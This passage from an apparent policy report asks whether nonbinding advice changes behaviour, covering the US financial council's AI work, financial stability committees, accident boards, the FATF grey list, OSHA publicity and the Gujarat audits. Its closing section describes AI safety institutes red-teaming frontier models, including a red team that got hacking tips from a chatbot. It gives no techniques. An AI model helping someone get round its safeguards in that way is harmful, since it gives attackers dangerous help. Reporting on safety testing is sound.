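2. Find regulations that hinder its responsible use by financial companies.
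3. Assess what AI investment and adoption mean for financial stability.

The third task covered the possibility that companies were investing in AI faster than customers were adopting it, as well as effects on jobs and dependence on borrowing, energy and supply chains. Bessent himself emphasized the second task. He warned against "a short-sighted focus on safety at all costs" and encouraged agencies to remove rules that discouraged experiments with AI.

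The council and the Treasury then held four roundtables with financial institutions, technology firms, regulators and other experts, beginning on 4 March 2026. Their purpose was to find the most valuable uses of AI and practical ways to expand them safely, according to FSOC's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*. The topics included cybersecurity and financial stability. At the council's March meeting, members also heard about the effects of rising AI investment, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

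In a June letter to the council, the fund association ICI recommended examining how regulators could better enforce existing rules before looking for gaps. It proposed a forum to share information about threats and develop nonbinding best practices. It also said financial firms needed enough documentation and transparency from their AI model vendors. Companies that buy AI were therefore asking its developers for something the council had not publicly requested.

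The council's work on AI has so far produced discussion and better-informed officials, but there is no public evidence that it has led an AI developer to make a costly change. The council has given developers no specific advice to follow, so they can't fairly be accused of ignoring it. In the summer of 2026, the European board published a warning about frontier AI, and the Financial Stability Board's chair wrote to governments about it. The US council discussed AI and cybersecurity in July, but the Treasury's accounts of the July and September meetings mention no warning or recommendation on frontier models.

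The council would struggle to compel an AI developer to do anything. Its mandate covers threats from outside finance, but it can designate only companies that do mainly financial business. This excludes a company that earns its money from AI models, however dangerous those models might be to banks. The council could recommend stricter rules for banks that use AI, or ask Congress for a law. It used the same tools for money market funds and stablecoins.

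### The Treasury secretary's influence

The Treasury secretary largely determines what the council works on. The secretary, whose department also has a part in plans for an AI standards body, calls the council's meetings, sets its agenda and budget, and can veto designations. The council's direction can change quickly, as it did on climate policy. Mnuchin did not regard climate change as the council's business, but his successor, Janet Yellen, made it a major focus. In September 2025, the council under Bessent unanimously abolished the two climate committees created under Yellen. Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell, who was a member when the council created the committees, also voted to end them.

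Bessent also broadened the council's idea of financial stability to include economic growth and economic security, meaning secure access to the resources and infrastructure the economy needs. Christina Skinner, the Treasury official who runs the council's staff, argued that regulators had focused too much on "trying to build the perfect levee". She said that growing incomes make debts easier to repay, while rules that restrain growth can weaken the system in the long run. Bessent cited Japan's lost decades and the eurozone debt crisis as examples of the danger of stagnation.

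This argument has some merit, since a country with no growth will struggle to repay its debts. But lending booms can look like growth while they last, and Skinner acknowledged that rapid credit growth without real growth is a strong predictor of crises. The new definition also lets the council treat regulation as a possible threat to stability. Its 2026 priorities were the resilience of markets, household finances, AI and crisis preparation. The work on markets included looking for rules that imposed undue costs.

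Regulators have moved quickly in this direction. In September 2026 the three main bank regulators told the council about new rules and guidance to simplify supervision, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), a republished Treasury statement. These changes fit the council's aims, although it keeps no record of compliance. Because presidents tend to appoint agency heads who share their views, many of these officials might have loosened the rules without encouragement from the council.

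At the same meeting, the council approved a budget of $9,337,069 for fiscal year 2027, which covers its staff at the Treasury and the office of its insurance expert. The budget was $10.1 million for 2026 and $14.8 million for 2025, although the council spent only $10.9 million in 2025. For 2026, the Treasury proposed a larger cut to the Office of Financial Research, which collects the council's data, reducing its staff from 196 to 72.

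Both bodies had also shrunk under Mnuchin and grown under Yellen. They are funded by a levy on large banks, which was meant to give them some independence from Congress's annual spending decisions but gives them little protection from the Treasury. No director of the research office has completed the six-year term, and the office has had no permanent director since 2022.

Some of the council's concerns persist across administrations. It has warned about cyberattacks under secretaries of both parties. Bessent also complained, reasonably, that earlier annual reports had described nearly every sector and major market as a vulnerability. The 2025 report concentrated its recommendations on four areas. A shorter list may get more attention, but it also makes what the secretary leaves out more important.

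### What the council's defenders say

The GAO concluded in 2016 that the council's powers did not match its mission. The council was responsible for responding to risks across the financial system, but it often could not make a regulator act. The GAO asked Congress to consider whether to change the law.

Defenders can reply that the council was never meant to replace the regulators. The Congressional Research Service sets out their case along with the criticisms. The council costs very little compared with its member agencies, so even modest benefits would justify it. It has kept regulators' attention on financial stability, and they have rarely disagreed in public. A warning from all of them may carry more weight than one from a single agency. The council also gives officials an established place to coordinate when a crisis begins.

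The last argument is weaker because officials did not rely on the council in recent emergencies. Since 2020, smaller groups outside it have coordinated policy on money market funds, stablecoins and the market for government debt. A council with 15 members may be too large for such work. Public agreement among members is also hard to interpret, because they may have settled their differences in private or avoided subjects on which they disagreed.

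A cyberattack exercise in June 2025 better shows what the council can do without ordering anyone to act. Members had asked for it after a briefing that March. Officials from six agencies worked through a simulated attack by a foreign government on two large banks, a payments system and a clearinghouse that stands between buyers and sellers. They found that if the clearinghouse lost its data, restoring an accurate record of trades would be slow and require manual work. They also identified questions about who would coordinate the response and speak to the public. The exercise did not require any agency to accept a new rule or any company to give up business, which probably made it much easier to arrange than reform of money market funds.

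## National financial stability committees compared across countries

The history of the US council can't show what a council with different powers would have achieved in the same country. Most large economies now have a financial stability committee, usually made up of bank regulators, the central bank and the finance ministry. Some are discussion groups, while others set rules for banks. Researchers can therefore check whether countries with stronger committees act more often when lending grows quickly. A pattern across dozens of countries is unlikely to be due to one determined minister.

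But governments choose what kind of committee to create. A country where the 2008 crisis was costly may want to restrain its banks, and may give its committee real powers for the same reason. It would then act more often than other countries even if the committee made no difference. Researchers can adjust for the cost of a country's crisis, but they have no good measure of its political will to restrain banks.

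### What the committees can do

The fullest comparison comes from two economists, Rochelle Edge of the Federal Reserve and Nellie Liang of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Edge and Liang (2019), in *New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks*, counted committees in 47 of 58 countries, up from 11 a decade earlier. They sorted the committees by their powers over measures that authorities tighten in booms and relax in downturns:

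- **Direct action:** Three committees, in France, Malaysia and the United Kingdom, could set such measures themselves or order others to act.
- **Comply or explain:** Ten could make recommendations that a regulator had to follow or answer.
- **Talk only:** The other 34 could at most give warnings or advice that nobody had to answer, and some existed only to share information.

Nearly three-quarters of the committees could not even demand a reply. One explanation, which Edge and Liang take from the political scientists Lombardi and Moschella, is that elected officials wanted to show angry voters they were doing something about the crisis, and a committee can serve that purpose without any powers.

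### Strong committees and the countercyclical buffer

A second study, *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Edge and Liang, 2020), tested whether the stronger committees made any difference. It looked at the countercyclical buffer, the extra capital that authorities can make banks hold in good times. The buffer is a good test because authorities have to reconsider it regularly, and raising it is unpopular while lending is growing and most people are benefiting.

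The study grouped the committees by whether they were established by law, had a chair, voted, and had useful tools. A formal role in recommending the buffer rate counted as a tool, so the strongest group consists mostly of well-organized advisory councils. Of its 13 committees, only the British and the French could set the buffer themselves, and the other 11 could only recommend a rate.

By May 2019, 14 countries had raised their buffers above zero. The last column of the table shows the estimated chance that an otherwise average country had a buffer in a given year between 2015 and 2019.

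| Type of committee | Countries | Had used the buffer | Estimated chance in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongest** | 13 | 7 | 21% |
| **In between** | 21 | 2 | 15% |
| **Weakest** | 13 | 2 | 7% |
| **No committee** | 11 | 3 | 17% |

Countries with the strongest committees were three times as likely to use the buffer as those with the weakest. They also responded more to credit booms. After two years of unusually fast credit growth, their estimated chance of using it rose from 21 to 50 percent, compared with a rise from 7 to 18 percent in countries with the weakest committees. This makes it more plausible that the committees were reacting to danger, although the study doesn't assess whether raising the buffer was the right decision.

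The 11 countries with no committee used the buffer almost as often as countries with the strongest committees. In those 11, a single authority, usually the central bank, was responsible for the stability of the whole system. A weak committee may be worse than none, perhaps because it adds meetings without making anyone responsible for a decision. But the evidence for this is thin, because the weakest group did no worse than the middle group in the simple count, and the estimated gap between the two was not statistically significant.

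Committees with fewer agencies were also more likely to use the buffer. A strong committee of two agencies had a 50 percent chance of using it, compared with only 12 percent for a strong committee of five. Edge and Liang estimated that, leaving aside the advantage of strong powers, a country whose committee had more than three agencies was less likely to act than one with a single authority. Twenty-nine of the 47 committees were that large. Larger committees might reflect more complicated financial systems, where raising bank capital would push lending elsewhere, but committee size still mattered after the economists controlled for how developed each country's financial markets were.

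### How much of the effect comes from advice

The British and French committees didn't need to persuade anyone to raise the buffer. When Edge and Liang excluded them from the strongest group, the estimated effect shrank by more than a quarter and narrowly missed the loosest usual standard of statistical significance. The estimated chance of using the buffer was then 18 percent, about the same as for countries without a committee. Five of the 11 remaining countries had used it, compared with three of the 11 without a committee, so the apparent advantage of strong advisory committees is a difference of only two countries.

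The study also reports a much higher chance, 45 to 50 percent, for countries where the committee or finance ministry sets the buffer or the committee formally advises on it. This figure combines a binding power with advice. When the economists estimated the two separately, the power to set the buffer had a clear effect. The estimated effect of advice was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

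Some individual cases are more encouraging. Iceland's committee advised the bank regulator to set the buffer at 1 percent in January 2016, and later to raise it to 1.25 and then 1.75 percent. The regulator followed the advice each time. In Germany, where the committee also advises and the regulator decides, the regulator chose 0.25 percent in 2019, the smallest possible step. It cancelled the increase in March 2020, when the pandemic began, before banks had to hold the extra capital. The study counts both countries equally as users of the buffer because it records only whether the rate was above zero.

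### Did the committees cause the difference?

Rescuing banks after 2008 cost an average of 6 percent of national output in the countries with the strongest committees, compared with 3 percent in those with the weakest. Painful crises could therefore have produced both strong committees and strict policies. But the effect of strong committees remained when Edge and Liang adjusted for the cost of the rescues and, in another version, for the share of bank loans that had gone bad. National wealth doesn't explain the effect either, since the weakest committees were also mostly in rich countries with large financial sectors.

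They then modeled both decisions together: whether a country had a strong committee and whether it used the buffer. The effect again held, but none of the factors they used to predict strong committees, such as wealth and crisis costs, was statistically significant. Because the model doesn't explain why some countries created strong committees, it provides only weak evidence against a hidden cause behind both decisions.

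Edge and Liang also found, across 52 countries, that those with strong committees did not tend to impose higher surcharges on their largest banks. We would expect them to if some governments were simply eager to restrain banks. Edge and Liang's explanation is that bank regulators write the surcharge rule once, mostly following an international formula, while the buffer must be reassessed at regular intervals, which gives a committee repeated chances to influence it. The result is evidence against eagerness as the full explanation, but it is not decisive because surcharges varied so little. Of the 30 countries whose lowest surcharge was at least 1 percent, 25 had chosen exactly 1 percent, so even eager governments usually set the same surcharge as others.

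The buffer was also a relatively easy test. The economists left out limits on mortgages because these affect people's lives more directly and would probably need even stronger committees. In the European board's housing cases, governments accepted higher bank capital far more readily than limits on borrowers. Any success strong committees had with the buffer may not carry over to measures that voters notice.

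### Central banks, ministers and speed

An earlier International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Macroprudential Framework* (Lim, Krznar, Lipinsky and colleagues, 2013), compared how quickly authorities in 39 countries acted. It found that countries used macroprudential tools sooner when they gave the central bank an important role. The proposed explanation is that central bankers don't face elections, so they can accept unpopular measures whose benefits come years later. For similar reasons, the Fund has warned that politicians on financial stability committees may cause delay.

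Edge and Liang's results don't support this view. Central banks that controlled the buffer were no more likely to use it than independent bank regulators were. The buffer was in use in four of the six countries where a committee or the government set it, but in only six of the 34 where the central bank did. Ministers responsible for a decision may be more willing to act than the Fund feared, though six countries are far too few to be sure.

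The two studies also cover different periods and places. Lim and colleagues used institutions as they stood in 2011, before many of the committees existed, and their sample leaned towards emerging economies. They measured the response to rapid credit growth between 2008 and 2011, before the countercyclical buffer was available. A central bank may well use existing tools quickly but adopt new ones more slowly. Neither study shows that changing who is in charge would change how fast a given country acts.

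### Later studies

The final version of the buffer study, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Edge and Liang, 2022), again found that countries with stronger committees were more likely to raise the buffer, and that those where the committee or finance ministry controlled it were even more likely to do so.

European evidence supports the same conclusion. In a dissertation chapter written with Bernhard Herz, Keller (2023, *Essays on Financial Economics*) found that countries were more likely to use the buffer if their committee made the decision, and less likely if the central bank or bank regulator did. This confirmation is only partly independent, since the data end in 2019 and include many of the same decisions. The finding also concerns committees with decision-making power, so it provides little evidence about advisory ones.

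*From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025), which examined the European Union, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023, suggests that a country's stated policy may matter more than its committee. Countries with a policy of keeping a buffer even in normal times, so that they could release it in a sudden crisis, had buffers about 1 percentage point higher than other countries did. This is partly true by definition, because a country that promises to keep a positive buffer will usually have one. But countries with weaker committees adopted the policy too. Of the seven countries in the study that had adopted it by 2019, only Denmark and Iceland had a committee in Edge and Liang's strongest group. Britain, which the study leaves out, had both a similar policy and a strong committee. Norway and Ireland used the buffer despite having two of the weakest committees.

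Döme and Sigmund also found higher buffers where banks did not pay for their own supervision. They suggest that supervisors funded by banks may be more lenient or have too little money. The result barely met the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance, and they did not directly test the strength of committees.

Under international guidance, authorities should start from the credit gap, which measures how far a country's debt has risen above its long-term trend relative to the size of its economy. None of the studies found that this gap helped to predict which countries used the buffer. Döme and Sigmund found that the other indicators recommended by the European board didn't drive the decisions either, although the board had graded every country fully or largely compliant with its advice on setting the buffer. Both findings can be true because the advice allowed authorities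 to use their judgment. A country could study all the recommended indicators, report that it had done so, and then choose its rate for other reasons.

Ignoring the formula could be prudent. The credit gap was negative in many countries between 2015 and 2019, so following the formula strictly would have meant no buffer, and several northern European countries chose to be more cautious. The formula would have worked much better before 2008. Döme and Sigmund estimate that it would have made EU banks hold up to €287 billion of additional capital by the end of 2006, more than the roughly €240 billion that governments later spent supporting financial institutions.

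### Britain and Denmark

Comparing the British and Danish committees shows what a binding power adds in practice, because the two are similar in several other ways. Edge and Liang put both in their strongest group, each country's central bank chairs its committee, and both countries had a banking crisis that began in 2007 or 2008.

| | UK Financial Policy Committee | Danish Systemic Risk Council |
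|---|---|---|
| **Countercyclical buffer** | Sets it | Recommends a rate to the government |
| **Mortgage limits** | Can give binding directions on loan-to-value ratios | Can only recommend |
| **First lasting increase in the buffer** | 2017 | 2018 |

The British committee can move quickly because it doesn't need anyone's consent. It raised the buffer in March 2016, lowered it after the vote to leave the EU that summer, and restored it in 2017. It also gives advice. In June 2014 it made recommendations to the bank and conduct regulators about mortgage lending to homeowners, and it can advise the Treasury on which financial activities to regulate. Regulators have another reason to agree to its recommendations because they know it has binding powers over some of the same risks.

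The Danish council has no binding power, so it has to persuade ministers. In December 2017 it recommended a buffer of 0.5 percent to the minister for industry, business and financial affairs, and about six months later it recommended 1 percent. The government followed the advice, and Denmark acted on the buffer only about a year after Britain. That is a respectable result for an advisory body, although the government may already have favored a buffer.

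The European board advised Danish ministers to tighten limits on mortgages, but they refused, citing earlier measures and falling house prices. Denmark's own council would also have needed those ministers to agree, whereas the British committee could have imposed a loan-to-value limit itself.

Governments sometimes refuse advice about bank capital too. Belgium has no financial stability committee, and its central bank is responsible for financial stability but needs the finance ministry's approval for some rules. Edge and Liang report that when the central bank proposed making banks hold more capital against certain loans, based on each loan's risk, the ministry rejected the plan and asked for more analysis. Such a request is hard to criticize, and it delays the measure without the ministry having to deny the danger.

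## Accident investigators, blacklists, publicity and audits: measured effects

Financial stability committees mostly advise ministries and regulators, so their record is limited evidence of how companies respond to advice. Transport accident investigators send nonbinding recommendations directly to manufacturers and operators, and keep a public record of what happens next. Researchers in other fields have measured the effects of public lists, publicity and independent audits separately, which studies of financial committees could not do.

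### Accident boards

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes, train derailments, ship collisions and other transport accidents. It can't write rules, fine companies or ground aircraft. According to NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, it can "only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment". It addresses each recommendation to whoever is best able to act, such as a regulator, manufacturer, airline or union. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* says the board has issued more than 15,800 since 1967. The board lists them in a public database and follows each one until it closes the case, which usually takes several years.

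The board asks every recipient to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent. The U.S. Code requires the transport secretary, whose department includes the aviation and railroad regulators, to reply in writing within 90 days. The secretary must either accept a recommendation and propose a timetable or explain the refusal, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *§1135 Secretary of Transportation's Responses to Safety Recommendations*. The secretary also reports to Congress, and the board then has 90 days to send its comments to the responsible committees, according to FindLaw's *§ 1135. Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*.

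This comply-or-explain rule is much like the US financial council's, but the transport board uses it routinely because the deadline applies to every recommendation it sends the secretary.

In 2025 the board issued 131 recommendations, 14 of them urgent. That year it closed 67 cases because the recipient had taken acceptable action and nine because the recipient had not, so the action was acceptable in 88 percent of these cases. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* gives slightly lower official rates for 1988 to 2008, between 80.5 and 82.5 percent. The grades are stricter than the European board's in one respect, because NTSB's *status definitions* reserve "acceptable action" for completed work, and a well-argued refusal does not earn that grade.

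Still, 88 percent probably overstates the board's influence. The figure excludes open recommendations, and a recipient can in effect refuse one by never completing it. It also gives a corrected page in a maintenance manual the same weight as a safety system for a whole railroad. The board does not formally study the costs and benefits of its advice, so its statistics do not distinguish minor recommendations from major ones.

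In September 2022 a de Havilland Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a lock ring was missing from the mechanism that controls the plane's pitch, which had let a nut unscrew in flight. The board made three recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. The company told mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they repaired the mechanism or took it apart. It also warned operators about unapproved seals that made assembly errors more likely, and rewrote its assembly instructions. In April 2026 the board closed all three recommendations, judging the company's response satisfactory.

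These changes match the advice so closely that the board very probably influenced them, which is hard to say of most of the housing measures the European board graded. But revising a manual is cheap, and a manufacturer has its own strong reasons to prevent another crash.

Regulators have a poorer record, perhaps because the advice they receive often requires them to impose large costs on an industry. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, an analysis with journalists at Indiana University, covers 1,396 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration over 25 years. For nearly a quarter of them, the board either closed the recommendation because the agency's response was unacceptable or replaced it with a new one after another crash. Trains.com's *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism center's count that the railroad regulator had acted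 on only five of 81 recommendations. The average acceptance rate can therefore be high even if one regulator ignores most of the recommendations it receives.

The board's best-known recommendation to go unheeded for decades was for positive train control, which automatically stops a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. The board began asking for this kind of protection after two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. Railroads objected to the cost, and for almost 40 years the regulator did not require it. In 2008, a collision in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles killed 25 people and led Congress to require the system by law within weeks. The railroads finished installing it in December 2020.

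A disaster can also speed up the response to advice, though not always for long. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. That March the board issued urgent recommendations about the airport's airspace, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's annual report for 2025. The board's final report in January 2026 made 50 more recommendations. Six months later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said in a statement (NTSB, 2026) that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps. She called on Congress to act (WTOP, *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress*, 2026). Six months is a short time for advice that usually takes years to carry out, but the response was still much slower than in March 2025.

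The US Chemical Safety Board investigates explosions and leaks at industrial plants and has much the same powers. It can't fine or regulate anyone. The environment and workplace safety authorities have 180 days to answer its recommendations, twice as long as the transport secretary has. In 2006 it asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for a general rule on combustible dust, which is fine particles of materials such as sugar or metal that can explode. Two years later a dust explosion at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 people. OSHA started work on a rule in 2009 and dropped it in 2017.

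Aviation advice may be easier to carry out because aviation has a few large manufacturers that deal constantly with the same regulator, whereas the dust rule would have applied to a great many workplaces in unrelated industries. Both boards can put a regulator's refusal on record, but neither has any recourse if the regulator is willing to accept the embarrassment.

Neither board's record shows what would have happened without it. The boards make recommendations after accidents, when a company also faces lawsuits, worried customers and a regulator that could ground its product. The boards' advice may work partly because they give it to people who already want to act and need to know exactly what to do.

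### The Financial Action Task Force's grey list

The Financial Action Task Force, which the Group of Seven (G7) created in 1989, issues nonbinding recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. It also publishes a grey list of countries that have promised to correct serious weaknesses and a blacklist of countries that are not cooperating. In February 2021, the grey list had 19 countries and the blacklist had two, Iran and North Korea.

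The task force asks governments to take countermeasures against blacklisted countries, but grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions. Any financial harm from grey-listing comes from how banks and investors respond. A bank may have to examine payments from a grey-listed country more carefully, for example, and may decide its customers there aren't worth the extra work.

This pressure appears to have changed laws. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that listing significantly increased the number of states that made financing terrorism a crime. She argues that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, which made inaction more costly for their governments. A new criminal law is a real policy change that usually only a legislature can make. But a government can pass one to get off the list and then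 rarely prosecute anyone under it.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, estimated how much money the listed countries lost. The difficulty is that investors leave a country for many reasons, including higher US interest rates and a worse credit rating, and some of these may coincide with listing. Kida and Paetzold dealt with this in three steps:

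1. From 2,842 possible control variables, an algorithm selected those that best predicted capital inflows.
2. It then selected those that best predicted which countries would be grey-listed, and when.
3. An ordinary regression compared inflows with and without grey-listing, controlling for everything selected in either step.

The data covered 81 economies, mostly emerging and developing, from 2000 to 2017, and 28 of them had been on the grey list. Around the time of listing, capital inflows were lower by 7.6 percent of GDP. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, that would be $760 million less foreign money in the quarter. The loss was spread fairly evenly across direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans.

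This effect is very large and may be too large. Kida and Paetzold counted the period from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it, so bad news that came out before the listing could account for some of the loss. When they counted only one quarter on either side, the estimate fell to 4.8 percent. Grey-listing periods also made up only about 0.7 percent of their observations.

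In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) asked the narrower question of how much the formal listing adds to what banks and investors already knew. They estimated that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. They also tested for a sudden drop on the date of publication and found one of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Both results are well below the earlier estimate, but still substantial for a label with no legal force. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

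Leaving the list reversed only 40 to 70 percent of the decline. Banks that have ended a relationship with a foreign bank have to pay to rebuild it, and may not bother. This partial recovery gives governments a strong reason to avoid being listed, but it weakens the incentive for listed governments to comply, because they regain only part of what they lost.

Other studies have found much smaller effects or none. Kida and Paetzold, reviewing earlier work, describe one analysis that found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens. Another found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments from the rest of the world, with no consistent change in the payments they sent. Morse estimated that bank inflows fell by about 15 percent, but only ten countries in the data had been listed, and the fall is not statistically significant in a larger sample of countries. Lagarda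 and Verastegui note that results in this field depend on which countries researchers include and how they define listing.

The evidence that governments respond to the list is therefore better than the evidence about how much it costs them. A finance minister who believes that investors will leave has a reason to change the law, whether or not they would. Ministers might stop believing this if several governments stayed on the list without visible harm.

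None of this shows that money laundering has decreased. Lagarda and Verastegui say they measured pressure on countries' finances, not crime. The grey list is nonbinding, but it is backed by the blacklist and by the powerful governments that belong to the task force, which can restrict business with a country that stops cooperating.

### Press releases about workplace safety

According to Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*, OSHA began issuing press releases in 2009 about workplaces fined at least $40,000 for breaking safety rules. It sent the releases to local news outlets and trade publications.

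This cutoff made it possible to measure the effect of publicity separately from that of the fine. Suppose OSHA fines one factory $41,000 and another $39,000. The two have probably committed similar violations and pay almost the same amount, but OSHA issues a press release only about the first. If safety then improves more among the first factory's neighbors than among the second's, publicity is the likely reason.

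*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) made this comparison across about 150,000 inspections, according to IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*. Publicity about one workplace led others to comply much better with the rules and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement as a single press release. Compliance at other nearby workplaces improved by 73 percent, according to JLC's *Study*, an article in the construction trade press. Inspecting each of those workplaces directly would have improved compliance less.

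OSHA's press releases mainly affected companies that they did not name. *Regulation by Shaming*, in an earlier draft (Johnson 2017), calls this "general deterrence", as opposed to "specific deterrence" of the company in the press release. General deterrence means that an agency with few staff can influence a whole local industry by publicizing one well-chosen case.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers mainly feared how their own workers would react. A worker who reads about a dangerous plant nearby may question conditions at their own, and an employer can avoid a costly dispute by fixing the hazards first. This helps explain why local news mattered and why, as the American Economic Association points out in its account of the study, the effect could be weaker where unions have declined or local newspapers have closed. In the same account, Johnson suggested that social media might partly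 replace local news, and mentioned workers at Starbucks and Google who use it to publicize their employers' bad practices.

An advisory council could not count on the same results, because OSHA has binding powers. Its press releases announced fines for breaking the law, and it could inspect and fine neighboring companies too. The comparison at the cutoff removes the effect of the fine on the company that paid it, but a neighbor who reads the release still learns that inspectors are active nearby. A council's published warning about an AI model would be an opinion about risk, which the developer could dispute, and the council could not fine other developers.

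The study also concerns hazards that companies already knew how to fix and that hurt their own workers. Those workers could complain or leave, unlike strangers endangered by a product.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Publicity and public lists can only be as good as the information behind them. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their own auditors.

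Since 1996 the state's highly polluting factories had needed a yearly audit. An auditor was supposed to visit three times, measure air and water pollution, recommend improvements, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator. But the factory hired the auditor, as AI companies do when they commission outside audits of their systems. A proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories typically paid about 24,000 (roughly $480), so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

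Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the state's two largest cities and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- **Assignment:** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, so the plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
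- **Payment:** A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- **Checks:** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within two weeks and without warning.
- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

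Near the end of the trial, the researchers also had the colleges make surprise checks at plants under the old rules. Under those rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles. The colleges found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking too good to be true:

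| Particle readings just below the limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | Auditors' reports | Colleges' checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Old rules** | 73% | 19% |
| **New rules** | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. Because the same people became more honest when their incentives changed, better recruitment can't explain the result.

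Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

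The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. Those plants risked the most severe penalties if reports were accurate. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's utilities, compared with under 10 percent when pollution was less than 50 percent above the limit. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants had lost their electricity or water at least once. More accurate reports reduced pollution where a report of high pollution was likely to bring a severe penalty, and had little effect elsewhere.

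Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure exactly how much each contributed. The changes also depend on each other. Without random assignment, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract customers, and without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had its own effect. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new rules when the bonus began, but the experiment did not randomize the bonus separately from the other changes.

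The researchers tentatively put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but acknowledged that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges that checked the auditors might have begun to collude with them.

### Which mechanisms these results isolate

Johnson's study isolates the effect of publicity most cleanly, because workplaces just above and just below the cutoff paid nearly the same fines. The Gujarat trial isolates the effect of reliable information, because both groups of plants faced the same regulator and penalties but differed in whether the regulator could trust the reports it received. The estimates of a sudden drop at publication come close to isolating the market's reaction to a public label, though other news in the same weeks could have affected them.

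The evidence from accident boards does not show why recipients follow their advice. A recipient may comply because the advice is technically sound, because a refusal would be public, or because a regulator might otherwise make it compulsory. But of the bodies considered here, only accident boards regularly tell individual companies what to change without having binding powers.

In all four cases, some authority also had binding power. The aviation regulator can ground aircraft, the task force's members can restrict business with a country, OSHA can fine employers, and Gujarat's regulator can cut off a factory's electricity. The studies support the view that publicity and trustworthy information make companies and governments respond more when such a power exists, but they did not test either where no such power existed.

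## AI safety institutes and outside evaluators: what they changed at AI companies

The AI safety institutes are a closer test of non-binding advice. They examine models with the companies' permission and can't order anyone to act on the results. But OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed that they changed their products after the British and US institutes found flaws. Most of these changes repaired safeguards, and the companies had their own reasons to make those repairs. The changes are therefore weak evidence of how a company would respond to advice that would reduce its sales.

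### How pre-release testing works

The company decides whether to give testers access and what to provide. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the US center's parent agency, says developers often provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. This lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

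OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. Testing an early version gives the company more time to fix problems, but the results may not apply to the model that customers get.

Outside evaluators get access for varying lengths of time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the British institute began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI strengthened a prototype after each round, and the institute attacked it again.

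Some tests measure what a model can do, and others measure how hard its safeguards are to break. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes question sets, simulated cyberattacks and experiments with human volunteers. In one experiment, people without scientific training tried to write a laboratory procedure for work with viruses. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure, compared with those who had only the internet.

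A "red team" tests safeguards by acting as an attacker. The British red team recently took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

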